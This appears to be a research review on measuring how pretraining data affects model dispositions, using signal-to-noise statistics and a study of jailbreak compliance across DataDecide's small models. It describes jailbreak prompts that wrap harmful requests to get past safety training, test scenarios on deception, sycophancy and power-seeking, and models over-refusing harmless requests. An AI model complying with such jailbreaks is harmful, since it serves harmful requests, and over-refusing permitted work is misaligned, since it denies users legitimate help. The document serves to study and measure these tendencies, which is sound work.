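# Can Small Pretraining Models Reveal Differences in Disposition? Signal, Noise and Scale

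## What counts as a disposition, and what is a small ablation model?

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a passage. It writes by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. Developers first pretrain the model by running it over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on judgements about which answers are better.

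According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. At that price, developers cannot train the full model twice to find out which of two datasets is better.

Developers need to find out how their choices about data affect a model, because the effects are hard to guess. Raw web text is full of adverts, menus and duplicates, so developers filter it, remove duplicates and mix sources. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, call a corpus built with one set of such choices a data recipe. A recipe can look sensible and still work poorly. While building a public web corpus, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, removed duplicates across 96 snapshots of the web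 at once, expecting better models, and saw little improvement. In one snapshot from 2013, a tenth of the text survived, and a model trained on it was worse than one trained on the discarded text, which they had deduplicated separately.

So researchers use ablation models, which are small models trained only to compare training choices. A team trains several that are identical except for the one choice being compared, and gives them all the same tests. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DataComp-LM* that researchers had often compared datasets using models that also differed in architecture, computing power or training settings, which left it unclear whether the data had made the difference.

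Chance still affects the model, because training starts from random parameters and goes through the documents in a random order. A number called the pretraining seed determines both. If a team changes only the seed, it gets a sibling model, which has the same data recipe but behaves somewhat differently.

### The sizes in use

Li and colleagues built DCLM, a benchmark in which participants choose one of five scales and compete to assemble the best training set while the training settings stay fixed. The "1x" in a scale's name is a multiple of the compute-optimal token count. That count is about 20 training tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be close to the best use of a given amount of computing power.

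| DCLM scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Hours on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 |
| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 7,300 |

Training the smallest model would take one chip about a day, and the largest would take ten months. Small models are useful here only if they rank datasets as large ones do, so Li and colleagues compared ten ways of curating data across scales. Scores at 7B-1x had a correlation of 0.838 with scores at 400M-1x and 0.956 with scores at 1B-1x. These scores measure capability, so the correlations don't show that a ranking of datasets by, say, the toxicity of the resulting models would carry over as well.

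FineWeb's ablation models have 1.71 billion parameters, counting the embeddings (the table of numbers that represents each token), though people often assume the project chose its data using models of a billion or fewer. Penedo and colleagues trained them on about 28 billion tokens to test filters, and on 350 billion for some of the deduplication tests and for confirmation runs. For each version of the dataset, they trained two models with different seeds and different random samples of the text, then averaged the scores. In total, they trained more than 70 models, using about 80,000 H100 hours.

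DataDecide includes much smaller models. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from "4M" (3.7 million parameters) to "1B" (1.18 billion, excluding embeddings), on each of 25 data recipes with three seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. They used 100 tokens per parameter, five times the compute-optimal count. They ran all three 1B seeds to completion, but at smaller sizes they capped the second and third runs at a quarter of the compute of a 1B run. When they ranked the recipes using models of 150 million parameters, about 80% of the pairwise comparisons matched those at 1B, again on capability tests.

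Size labels are approximate. "1B" means 1.18 billion parameters in one project and 1.4 billion in another. Between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, DCLM has one scale and FineWeb has none. DataDecide has models at 150M, 300M, 530M and 750M, and its 1B models are slightly above this range. Because DataDecide released all of these models, they are the natural place to look for differences that it never measured.

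### Tendency and ability

They did measure capability (knowledge, reasoning and common sense), as did Li and colleagues in DCLM and Penedo and colleagues in FineWeb. A capability test has correct answers and a score expected from guessing. With four options per question, that score is 25%, so a model that scores 25% has failed. Li and colleagues account for guessing in their main metric by rescaling each task's accuracy as (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1. An accuracy of 40% on four-option questions becomes 0.2. Penedo and colleagues chose their benchmarks partly because models of this size score above chance on them.

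A disposition is a model's tendency to behave one way when it could also behave another, such as refusing a request rather than complying, admitting a mistake rather than hiding it, or flattering rather than disagreeing. Much of the recent literature calls this a "propensity". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in model behaviour. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that build the most advanced models, lists capabilities and propensities separately as sources of risk. Deception appears on both lists, first as something a model can do and then as something it tends to do.

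Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also give the distinction a mathematical form. In the standard model of a capability test, the probability that a system with ability $\theta$ succeeds on an item of difficulty $b$ is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and $a$ sets its steepness. More ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

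$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when it lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. The factor $A$ scales the peak to 1. One of their items offers a choice of $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system chooses the chance of $500 and an overcautious one chooses the certain $10, so both give up expected value, though either could calculate that the $30 option is best.

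This works because the item has a best answer. Many disposition items have none, or have one only by the testers' own standards. A model that favours an action other than the one the tester labelled "aligned" has not necessarily misread the question. Even with a written rubric for each trait, markers would agree less often on the right answer than they would on an arithmetic test. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) had one language model write 8,376 items covering 28 propensities. It labelled each item with the range of trait levels, on a scale from −3 to +3, at which the intended answer would be right. Another model then judged the range without seeing the first model's label. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

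The main problem with testing small models for dispositions is that the questions have no correct answers, so no score reliably indicates that a model failed to understand them. A model that picks the deceptive action in 50% of two-option scenarios may have a balanced tendency, but it may also be guessing because it understood nothing, or always picking the first option while the testers swap the order.

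Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran into this problem with models of 6.9 billion parameters, well above the usual ablation size. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's pretraining data, then gave the model a personality test. Each question had four answers, two expressing a trait strongly and two weakly, so random guessing would score 50%. On traits such as psychopathy, the model scored closer to chance than the one trained on unfiltered data, which they attributed to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. It also scored closer to chance on ordinary traits such as extraversion, but there they suggested that it had a neutral expectation about AI systems. Either explanation may be right, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

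Better test items help separate disposition from ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues write easy items so that ability does not limit the result, and they add a third option that no system with a strong bias in either direction should choose. A model that often picks the third option is probably guessing. Without such a check, testers comparing data recipes can mistake a change in ability for a change in disposition, because a recipe that only improves reading comprehension will also move scores away from 50%.

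### Three ways to score a disposition

The method that needs the least compute doesn't generate any text. The tester writes a scenario and two possible actions, then compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. Suppose the scenario is "The assistant finds a mistake in the report it sent yesterday. It decides to", and the endings are "tell the client" and "say nothing". If the model gives the first ending a probability of 0.03 and the second 0.02, a simple count records one honest choice. A continuous metric keeps more information because it uses the probabilities themselves. Here, the share for silence is 0.02 / (0.03 + 0.02), or 0.4. A sibling model with a share of 0.1 would get the same simple count. Magnusson and colleagues use this formula to measure capability, with the correct answer's probability as the numerator. They also compute versions that adjust for length, since longer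 endings tend to get lower probabilities.

Tice and colleagues built 4,174 two-action scenarios about deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), power-seeking and similar topics. They gave the model each scenario in eight prompt formats, combining four variations in syntax with both answer orders. Their personality test compares only the probabilities of the option letters. This requires a model that can handle multiple-choice questions, so they mixed a billion tokens of such questions into the last part of training. A much smaller model may never learn the format, so comparing whole endings seems safer at ablation size. Both methods measure what the model predicts an AI assistant would do, which, as Tice and colleagues acknowledge, may differ from what the model would do itself.

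Another method is to have the model write text and then rate that text with a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into categories. A tester might give a base model the opening "The new neighbours moved in on Saturday, and by Sunday everyone", collect 25 continuations, and find that the classifier flags two as toxic, a rate of 8%. This is closer to measuring behaviour than comparing probabilities is, and it suits base models, which only continue text. However, the classifier's mistakes affect the result. The method can also make a weak model look better than it is, because a continuation that collapses into repetition is unlikely to be rated toxic.

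Base models have not been trained to decline requests, so researchers give each one the same brief post-training before counting refusals. They then ask a question such as "How can I read my sister's messages without her knowing?" and collect 20 answers. If 13 are refusals, the refusal rate is 65%. An otherwise identical model trained with a different data recipe might refuse nine times, or 45%.

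Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) applied this method to DataDecide's 1B models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took three base models for each of the 25 recipes and trained each on example conversations, some of them about safety, and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They trained each base model twice this way, with the examples in a different order each time, which gave 150 models. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, and a classifier labelled the refusals. So that gibberish wouldn't be mistaken for compliance, they counted only answers that passed an automatic check for repetition and for echoes of the prompt.

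Because all the models get the same post-training, a difference in refusal rates must come from the base models or from chance. It may not be purely a difference in disposition. Chang and colleagues' main prompts are jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past the model's safety training, and a model that fails to detect the request will comply regardless of its disposition.

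Whichever method the testers use, the score depends partly on things unrelated to the data recipe. Another pretraining run on the same recipe produces a different model. Changing the prompt format, even just replacing "Answer:" with "Response:", can change how the same model behaves. The test items are a sample of the scenarios the testers could have written, and a different sample might contain more tempting or more confusing situations. When the model writes freely, each answer is also drawn at random, so the model may refuse a request and then comply with the identical request a moment later. Comparing probabilities removes this randomness but not the other sources of variation. A gap between two recipes is evidence about the data only if it is larger than the gaps this variation produces by itself. Formal measures of signal and noise are based on this idea.

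## How do researchers tell whether a test gives enough signal at small scale?

Penedo and colleagues chose benchmarks for FineWeb's ablation models on which scores differed little between runs using different random samples of the same dataset, rose steadily or nearly so during training, and were better than random guessing for models of that size. The eight benchmarks include HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

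Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) later turned these rules into numerical limits in *FineWeb2*, where they screened 197 candidate tests in nine languages and kept 84. They measured steadiness with Spearman's rank correlation between training step and score, which is 1 if the score rises at every step, −1 if it falls at every step and near 0 if it has no consistent trend. They required an average of at least 0.5. To measure noise, they trained four models on unfiltered web text with different seeds and calculated the standard deviation of the scores, which is roughly their typical distance from the average. The average score had to be at least 20 times the standard deviation, and the best model had to beat guessing by at least three standard deviations. They relaxed the noise limit for tests in which the model writes its own answer, because these were much noisier. Disposition tests that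 count refusals or classify a model's continuations also rely on free writing, so they may well have the same problem.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) had earlier used the same ratio of average score to seed noise in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models of 7 billion parameters on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting parameters. On HellaSwag, the final scores averaged 70.1% with a standard deviation of 0.12 points, a ratio of about 600. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, the ratio was about 7. They advised anyone comparing datasets to look for an improvement larger than the spread between seeds.

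Madaan and colleagues' MMLU result shows why this ratio isn't enough. Their ten models averaged 25.9%, when guessing gives 25%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. The ratio was therefore 52, well above FineWeb2's minimum of 20, even though the models did little better than guessing. The result would fail the rule about chance, because a lead of 0.9 points is less than two standard deviations. When they scored the same questions by the probability of each full answer instead of its letter, the average rose to 37.5% and the standard deviation fell to 0.12 points. But even a high average with little noise doesn't mean that a test can distinguish between models, so researchers also have to give it to models that differ.

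### Dividing signal by noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, did this with models trained on different data using similar amounts of compute. They define signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, divided by the average score:

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar m}$$

Here $m_j$ is the final score of model $j$, and $\bar m$ is the average over all the models.

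They measure noise within a single training run. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training goes on, and the score wobbles from one checkpoint to the next. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1B model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, ranged over 1.7 points. If $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the scores of the last $n$ checkpoints and $\bar c$ is their average, then

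$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar c}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-\bar c)^2}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise.

Suppose four data recipes produce models that score 40%, 42%, 45% and 49% on a reading test. The average is 44% and the largest gap is 9 points, so the signal is 9/44, or 0.205. The model that finished at 45% scored 44, 45, 46, 45 and 45 at its last five checkpoints. The standard deviation of those scores is 0.71, and dividing it by their average of 45 gives a noise of 0.0157. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 13.

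Checkpoint noise is easy to measure because it requires only a single run. But a team comparing recipes needs to know how much the score would change if they repeated the run with another seed. Heineman and colleagues tested whether checkpoint noise could stand in for this variation by training 20 models of 1B parameters on one corpus, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with noisier checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs. A straight-line fit between the two measures had an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in one that the fit to the other accounts for) of 0.82 for starting parameters and 0.86 for data order.

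This is good evidence that checkpoint noise can rank tests by how noisy they are. It doesn't show that checkpoint noise and run-to-run noise are the same size, since $R^2$ would be just as high if run-to-run noise were always twice as large. All 30 benchmarks measure knowledge, mathematics or coding. The experiment doesn't rule out a disposition that barely changes between checkpoints but settles at a different level in each run.

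### Do the small models pick the right data?

A good ratio is useful only if it goes with good decisions. In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues measured decisions directly. For each pair of data recipes, they checked whether the small models put the two in the same order as the 1B models did. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the order matches. With $K$ recipes there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so if $C$ of them match, then

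$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{2C}{K(K-1)}$$

The order at 1B comes from each recipe's average score over three runs. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so the roughly 80% accuracy of the 150M models means that they ordered about 240 pairs correctly, compared with about 150 expected by chance.

Some of those 60 may be errors in the reference. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some recipes, the standard deviation between 1B runs reached 2 points of accuracy on most tasks. With that much noise, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 1B models can't reliably order recipes whose scores differ by less than that either.

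They also looked at why some tests led to better decisions than others. For each test, they calculated the standard deviation between seeds, averaged over recipes, and the standard deviation between the recipes' average scores. Some tests, such as MMLU, worked well because scores varied little between seeds. ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions, worked well because the recipes' average scores differed widely.

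Heineman and colleagues tested their ratio on the same collection of models. They used models of 60M to 750M parameters to predict the order at 1B and compared the results across benchmarks. Signal alone and noise alone had little relation to decision accuracy, but the ratio of signal to noise correlated with it at 0.79 ($R^2 = 0.63$). The table gives some of their figures for ordinary accuracy scores, with ratios from the 1B models and decision accuracies from using 150M models to predict the order at 1B.

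| Test | What it measures | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Factual recall | 27.9 | 68% |
| ARC Easy | Simple science questions | 21.0 | 93% |
| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations | 11.8 | 74% |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 9.8 | 89% |
| SocialIQA | Social common sense | 5.5 | 55% |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 4.2 | 73% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1.2 | 46% |

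The relation is clear at the extremes but weaker in between. TriviaQA has the highest signal-to-noise ratio here but does worse than PIQA, which has one of the lowest. A ratio calculated at 1B may not be a good indication of how well a test works at 150M if the test is too hard for models that small.

Li and colleagues had used correlations to study the same question. Scores at 7B-1x had a correlation of 0.838 with scores at 400M-1x, 0.956 with those at 1B-1x and 0.982 with those at 3B-1x. They describe these as rank correlations, but the numbers are Pearson's $r$, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. A few very good or very bad curation methods can raise $r$ even if the methods in between change order, so 0.838 at 400M isn't directly comparable with DataDecide's 80% decision accuracy. Kendall's $\tau$, a true rank correlation, equals twice the decision accuracy minus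 1 when there are no ties, so 80% corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.6.

### Where the method fails for dispositions

Many dispositions that matter for safety have rates close to zero in ordinary text, and dividing signal and noise by the mean then distorts their ratio. Suppose one model writes toxic text in 0.2% of its continuations and another in 2%, and both rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points across checkpoints. The gap of 1.8 points is nine times the noise. But relative to each model's mean rate, the noise is 100% for the first model and 10% for the second, an average of 55%. The signal is the gap divided by the average of the two rates, 1.8/1.1, or 1.64, so the ratio is only about 3. If the tester counts harmless continuations instead, the means become 99.8% and 98%, and the same data give a ratio of about 9.

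If the signal and the noise were divided by the same mean, the means would cancel in the signal-to-noise ratio. They don't cancel when testers apply Heineman and colleagues' formula directly, because each model's noise is then divided by that model's own mean before averaging over models. The ratio can therefore depend on which rate testers report. This doesn't matter on a capability test, where everyone counts correct answers, but a tester measuring a disposition could just as reasonably report the refusal rate or the compliance rate.

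Relative noise can be large when a test's scores are close to zero. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines tests for sparse autoencoders, which are tools for analysing a model's internal activity. Across five seeds, relative noise was at most 1.2% for several measures with scores above 0.7, but 16–39% for one measure at settings where its score was close to zero. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of training models to refuse, does not report relative deviations because averages near zero make small differences look large.

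The largest gap is flawed in a different way because it grows with the number of models even when the recipes make no difference. If scores vary randomly along a bell curve, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 1.1 standard deviations for two models, 3.1 for ten and 3.9 for 25. So 25 identical recipes would have a ratio of about 4 if run-to-run noise and checkpoint noise were equal, which makes PIQA's 4.2 look much less impressive. Noise between runs also widens the gap, so the numerator includes some of the noise it is supposed to exceed. A single unusual recipe can also determine the result.

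This does limited harm when researchers rank capability tests, because every test compares the same 25 recipes. It matters more for dispositions, where it isn't yet clear whether the recipes differ at all. The measure should be close to zero when the recipes all behave alike.

FineWeb's other two rules require the tester to know which direction is better. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025) sets out the rules of a contest to design tests for models early in training, and its formula for steadiness has the same requirement. This part of the score is Spearman's correlation between time and performance, with negative values set to zero. If flattery fell steadily during training, a test that counted flattering answers would score 0 on this part, but the same test would score 1 if it counted frank answers instead. A test of a disposition that forms early and then stays constant would also score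 badly, even if the measurement were excellent.

A better requirement is that a test keeps models in the same order as training continues. The competition also rewards tests that do this, and Penedo and colleagues calculated a similar measure for FineWeb2, though they couldn't find a reliable threshold for it. If one recipe's models refuse more than another's at every late checkpoint, that difference is informative whether or not refusing is good.

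Researchers can't screen disposition items by checking whether a model scores above chance. A score of 50% doesn't have to mean the model is guessing, and a model that always answers "yes" could score far from 50% without understanding the questions. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports this problem in yes/no tests such as BoolQ. The developers of this family of open language models were using Heineman and colleagues' ratio to choose benchmarks, and they dropped such tests because models usually swung between predicting the more common answer and the less common one. In a yes/no test of honesty, such a swing could look like a large change in character.

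Testers can separately check whether the model understands the scenario, for example by asking which of the two actions involves telling the client about the mistake. That question has a correct answer, so the rule about chance applies to it.

### A ratio that works without a right answer

What is left of the method is the comparison at its centre, between how much recipes differ and how much runs of the same recipe differ. A standard statistical technique, the analysis of variance, makes this comparison without dividing by the mean or relying on the extremes. Suppose there are $K$ recipes with $R$ runs each, and $y_{kr}$ is the score of run $r$ on recipe $k$. The run-to-run variance is the average squared distance of runs from their own recipe's mean $\bar y_k$, with a small correction for having estimated that mean:

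$$s^2_{\text{run}} = \frac{1}{K(R-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(y_{kr}-\bar y_k)^2$$

The between-recipe variance starts from the spread of the recipe means around the overall mean $\bar y$. Those means would differ a little even if the recipes were equivalent, because each is an average of only $R$ noisy runs, so the formula subtracts the expected amount:

$$s^2_{\text{recipe}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2 - \frac{s^2_{\text{run}}}{R}$$

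The adapted signal-to-noise ratio is

$$Q = \frac{s^2_{\text{recipe}}}{s^2_{\text{run}}}$$

If the recipes don't differ, $Q$ is close to zero on average, regardless of how many recipes are compared. An individual estimate can be negative, and testers usually report it as zero. $Q$ is the same whether the score is the percentage of toxic continuations or of harmless ones, because subtracting every score from 100% changes neither variance.

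For example, suppose three recipes have three runs each, with toxicity rates of 2%, 3% and 4% for the first recipe, 3%, 4% and 5% for the second, and 6%, 7% and 8% for the third. The variance within each recipe is 1. The recipe means are 3, 4 and 7, and their variance is 4.33. Subtracting 1/3 leaves 4, so $Q$ is 4. The standard deviation is 2 points between recipes and 1 point between runs of the same recipe.

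$Q$ also has a direct link to decisions. If recipe effects and run-to-run noise both follow bell curves, then the probability that a single run of each recipe puts a random pair in the right order is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{Q}$$

The probability that the test ranks two models in their true order is 50% when $Q$ is 0, 75% when $Q$ is 1 and 85% when $Q$ is 4. The true order here is the one at the same model size, and it may not hold in larger models.

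Standard deviations work almost as well as the largest gap. Heineman and colleagues compared about 20 measures of spread and found that the largest gap predicted decision accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.569, while the standard deviation divided by the mean had an $R^2$ of 0.566. Magnusson and colleagues compare seed noise with the spread of recipe means, which is nearly the same calculation without the squaring and subtraction.

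A capability experiment shows what a strong result looks like. *ReScraper* (2026), which introduces a method for cleaning web pages, compares its corpus with another called UltraX by training five 400M models on each. The mean score on the main capability measure was 0.154 for ReScraper (standard deviation 0.0039) and 0.142 for UltraX (standard deviation 0.0036). $Q$ is about 5.3, and every ReScraper run scored higher than every UltraX run. Two corpora are too few to show much about how recipes differ in general, but the difference between these two is clear.

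Calculating $Q$ requires several full runs per recipe, and checkpoints from a single run can't replace them. DataDecide already has three full runs for each of its 25 recipes at 1B parameters, which is enough to estimate run-to-run noise well if that noise is similar across recipes. $Q$ doesn't separate disposition from ability, so testers still need to check understanding separately. It also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of items and prompt format, because these are the same for all the models.

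Existing data allow a rough estimate of $Q$ for refusals. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in how often DataDecide's 1B models comply with jailbreaks to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. That makes $Q$ about 1.5, or just under 1 if the post-training seed also counts as noise. The 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%, so both values are imprecise.

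## How much does a disposition score change when only the training run changes?

The refusal rates of DataDecide's 1B models show fairly directly how much a score changes between training runs, because Chang and colleagues did three pretraining runs per recipe and post-trained each with two seeds. Two models built on the same base model can differ only because of chance in post-training. If models built on different runs of the same recipe differ by more than that, the extra difference comes from chance in pretraining. Any further difference between recipes comes from the data.

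The main test has 3,212 jailbreak prompts. A model's compliance rate is the share of its coherent answers that WildGuard, an automatic classifier, doesn't label as refusals. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, giving about 64,000 answers, so random sampling moves the rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. Nearly all the variation between models therefore comes from training.

### How often a model complies

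Chang and colleagues give an interval for each source's share of the variance in compliance rates. The interval shows how much that share could change with a different set of recipes.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

$Q$ is just under 1 when both kinds of seed are counted as noise, but the interval for the recipe's share allows values from about 0.14 to 2.3.

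They also found that a single model's compliance rate estimates its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. The standard deviation between recipes is 3.5 points, so the data and chance contribute about equally to the differences between models. Squaring these figures gives a recipe variance of 12.3 and a noise variance of 11.8, which makes the recipe's share 51%. The table has 49% because its shares are corrected for WildGuard's errors. Without that correction, the published share is also 51%. On this uncorrected scale, $Q$ is 1.04.

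A ratio of 1.04 implies that a team training one model per recipe will put about 25% of pairs of recipes in the wrong order. When Chang and colleagues compared the order from one model per recipe with the order from all six, 23.4% of the comparisons were reversed. That is slightly below the prediction, partly because the six include the model being checked, which makes agreement more likely.

With three base models per recipe, each post-trained once, the standard error falls from 3.44 points to 1.99 ($3.44/\sqrt{3}$). By the same figures, post-training a single base model with three seeds would reduce it only to about 3.0 points, because all three models would share whatever was unusual about that pretraining run.

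Much of the signal comes from one recipe, which keeps only the 3% of documents that a classifier rates as most educational. Its models comply 66.4% of the time, while the averages for the other 24 recipes range from 46.4% to 57.6%. If we leave out this recipe and subtract the noise that remains in each average, the standard deviation between recipes falls from 3.5 points to about 2.1. With the same noise as before, $Q$ is only about 0.4, and comparing one model per recipe would rank a pair of recipes correctly about 68% of the time. A small experiment may well detect an unusual recipe like this one, but most of the others are hard to tell apart on this test.

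The classifier, WildGuard, is another source of doubt. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of answers by hand and counted about 30% as compliance, while WildGuard counted 55%. It rarely missed compliance but often labelled refusals as compliance. If it made this mistake equally often for every recipe, the comparison between recipes would still hold, but the sample had only about 16 answers per recipe, too few to check this.

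Chang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second classifier, Qwen3Guard, and on other kinds of prompt. The values of $Q$ below follow from the recipe's share, with both kinds of seed counted as noise.

| Prompts | Answers counted | Recipe's share of variance | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Not a refusal (WildGuard) | 51% | 1.0 |
| Jailbreaks | Not a refusal (Qwen3Guard) | 23% | 0.3 |
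| Jailbreaks | Not a refusal, where both classifiers agree | 39% | 0.6 |
| Jailbreaks | Harmful (WildGuard) | 64% | 1.8 |
| Plain harmful requests | Not a refusal (WildGuard) | 62% | 1.6 |
| Harmless requests | Not a refusal (WildGuard) | 12% | 0.1 |

With Qwen3Guard, the pretraining run accounts for 49% of the variance, more than twice the recipe's share. Qwen3Guard was right on about 60% of the hand-labelled answers where the classifiers disagreed, so there's no good reason to prefer the more encouraging result. The intervals are too wide to establish whether the run or the recipe matters more on harmful prompts. The estimate of $Q$ for refusals is near 1, but the true value could easily be a third of that or nearly twice as much.

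The result is clearer for harmless requests, where the pretraining run accounts for 72% of the variance (interval 50–89%) and the recipe for 12% (0–30%). A team that trained one model per recipe to find out which data makes models overcautious would mostly be measuring chance differences between pretraining runs.

Capability may account for part of the recipe's share. Across the 25 recipes, those whose models have a higher average score on ten capability tests tend to produce models that comply less with jailbreaks (correlation −0.41). Chang and colleagues give no interval for this correlation, and the unusual recipe may strongly influence it.

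### Which prompts a model complies with

Two models can comply equally often but with different prompts. To check for this, Chang and colleagues calculated each model's compliance rate on every prompt, then correlated these rates for each pair of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models' rates rose and fell together from prompt to prompt, in exact proportion.

With only 20 answers per prompt, luck would keep the correlation below 1 even if the two models were identical. They corrected for this with a formula from 1904:

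$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}}$$

Here $r$ is the observed correlation, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two models' rates. Each model's reliability comes from splitting its answers in half, comparing the rates from the two halves, and adjusting the result to the full 20 answers. For one recipe, the correction raised the correlation between models sharing a base model from 0.93 to 0.98, and between models from different runs from 0.77 to 0.81.

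| What the two models share | 1B, all 25 recipes | 1B, one recipe | 300M, one recipe | 150M, one recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| The same recipe but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 0.814 | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Neither recipe nor run | 0.779 | – | – | – |

Changing the pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the recipe lowers it by only another 0.032. The same order holds in all 25 recipes. So the data recipe substantially affects how often a model complies but has little effect on which prompts it complies with.

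This is possible because a correlation doesn't depend on either model's average. For example, one model might comply with four prompts 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, while a model from another recipe complies 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. The second model's average is 10 points higher, but the correlation between the two is 1. A third model, from another run of the first recipe, might have rates of 40%, 20%, 80% and 60%. Its average is the same as the first model's, but their correlation is only 0.6.

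The real models follow this pattern loosely. The published figures imply that on a typical prompt, a run's compliance rate differs by about 15 points from what is usual for its recipe. These differences go in both directions, so they largely cancel when the tester averages over thousands of prompts, and the pretraining run changes the overall rate by only about 2.7 points. If a recipe makes models slightly more compliant on most prompts, that effect doesn't cancel, so it shows up in the average.

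The recipe that keeps only the most educational 3% of documents is an exception here too. Its models correlate at 0.647 with models from other recipes, compared with 0.794 between its own runs. Data that is unusual enough can therefore change both how many prompts a model complies with and which ones.

It is much easier to identify a model's pretraining run from its compliance rates than to identify its recipe. Chang and colleagues compared the compliance rates of two models from each of 75 pretraining runs and correctly matched all 75 pairs. With a random selection of 50 prompts, they found the right partner 98% of the time. The recipe also affects compliance rates. When they tried to identify the recipe of a model from a run they had left out, they succeeded in 24 of 50 cases (48%), compared with the 4% expected from guessing.

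Models that share a base model write very similar answers, so a classifier could make the same mistakes on both models' answers and exaggerate their agreement. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one. With their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.156 higher between models with the same base model than between models from different runs (interval 0.036–0.294). With WildGuard's labels for the same answers, it was 0.203 higher. The difference is real, though the classifier may exaggerate it. It also barely changed when the researchers replaced the safety examples used in post-training with examples from other sources.

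The smaller models in the table all come from one recipe, with three pretraining runs at each size and four post-training seeds per run. At 150M and 300M, too, the pretraining run has a large effect on which prompts a model complies with. Testing whether recipes differ by more than runs do would require a second recipe at these sizes, so the estimate of $Q$ applies only at 1B.

The smaller models also refuse less. The average compliance rate is 78% at 150M and 70% at 300M, compared with 49% at 1B, and there is no prompt that the 150M models always refuse. The closer the rate is to 100%, the less a recipe can raise it. The small runs also differ in a way that isn't purely random. Some continued well past their planned length, so their learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) may have differed when Chang and colleagues took the checkpoints.

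### Repeating a seed doesn't repeat the run

Training every recipe with the same seed might reduce noise if the seed completely determined the run. Chang and colleagues tested how much a seed determines by pretraining one of the 1B models twice more from its original seed. Each rerun took about 745 hours on H200 chips. The reruns had the same starting parameters and document order as the original run. They also used the same hardware and software as each other, but both differed from the original's.

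After post-training, models from these three same-seed runs had an average correlation of 0.844 (interval 0.835–0.853), compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models sharing a base model. Using the same seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between 0.814 and 0.985. The two reruns were hardly more similar to each other than to the original, so the change in hardware and software explains little of the remaining gap.

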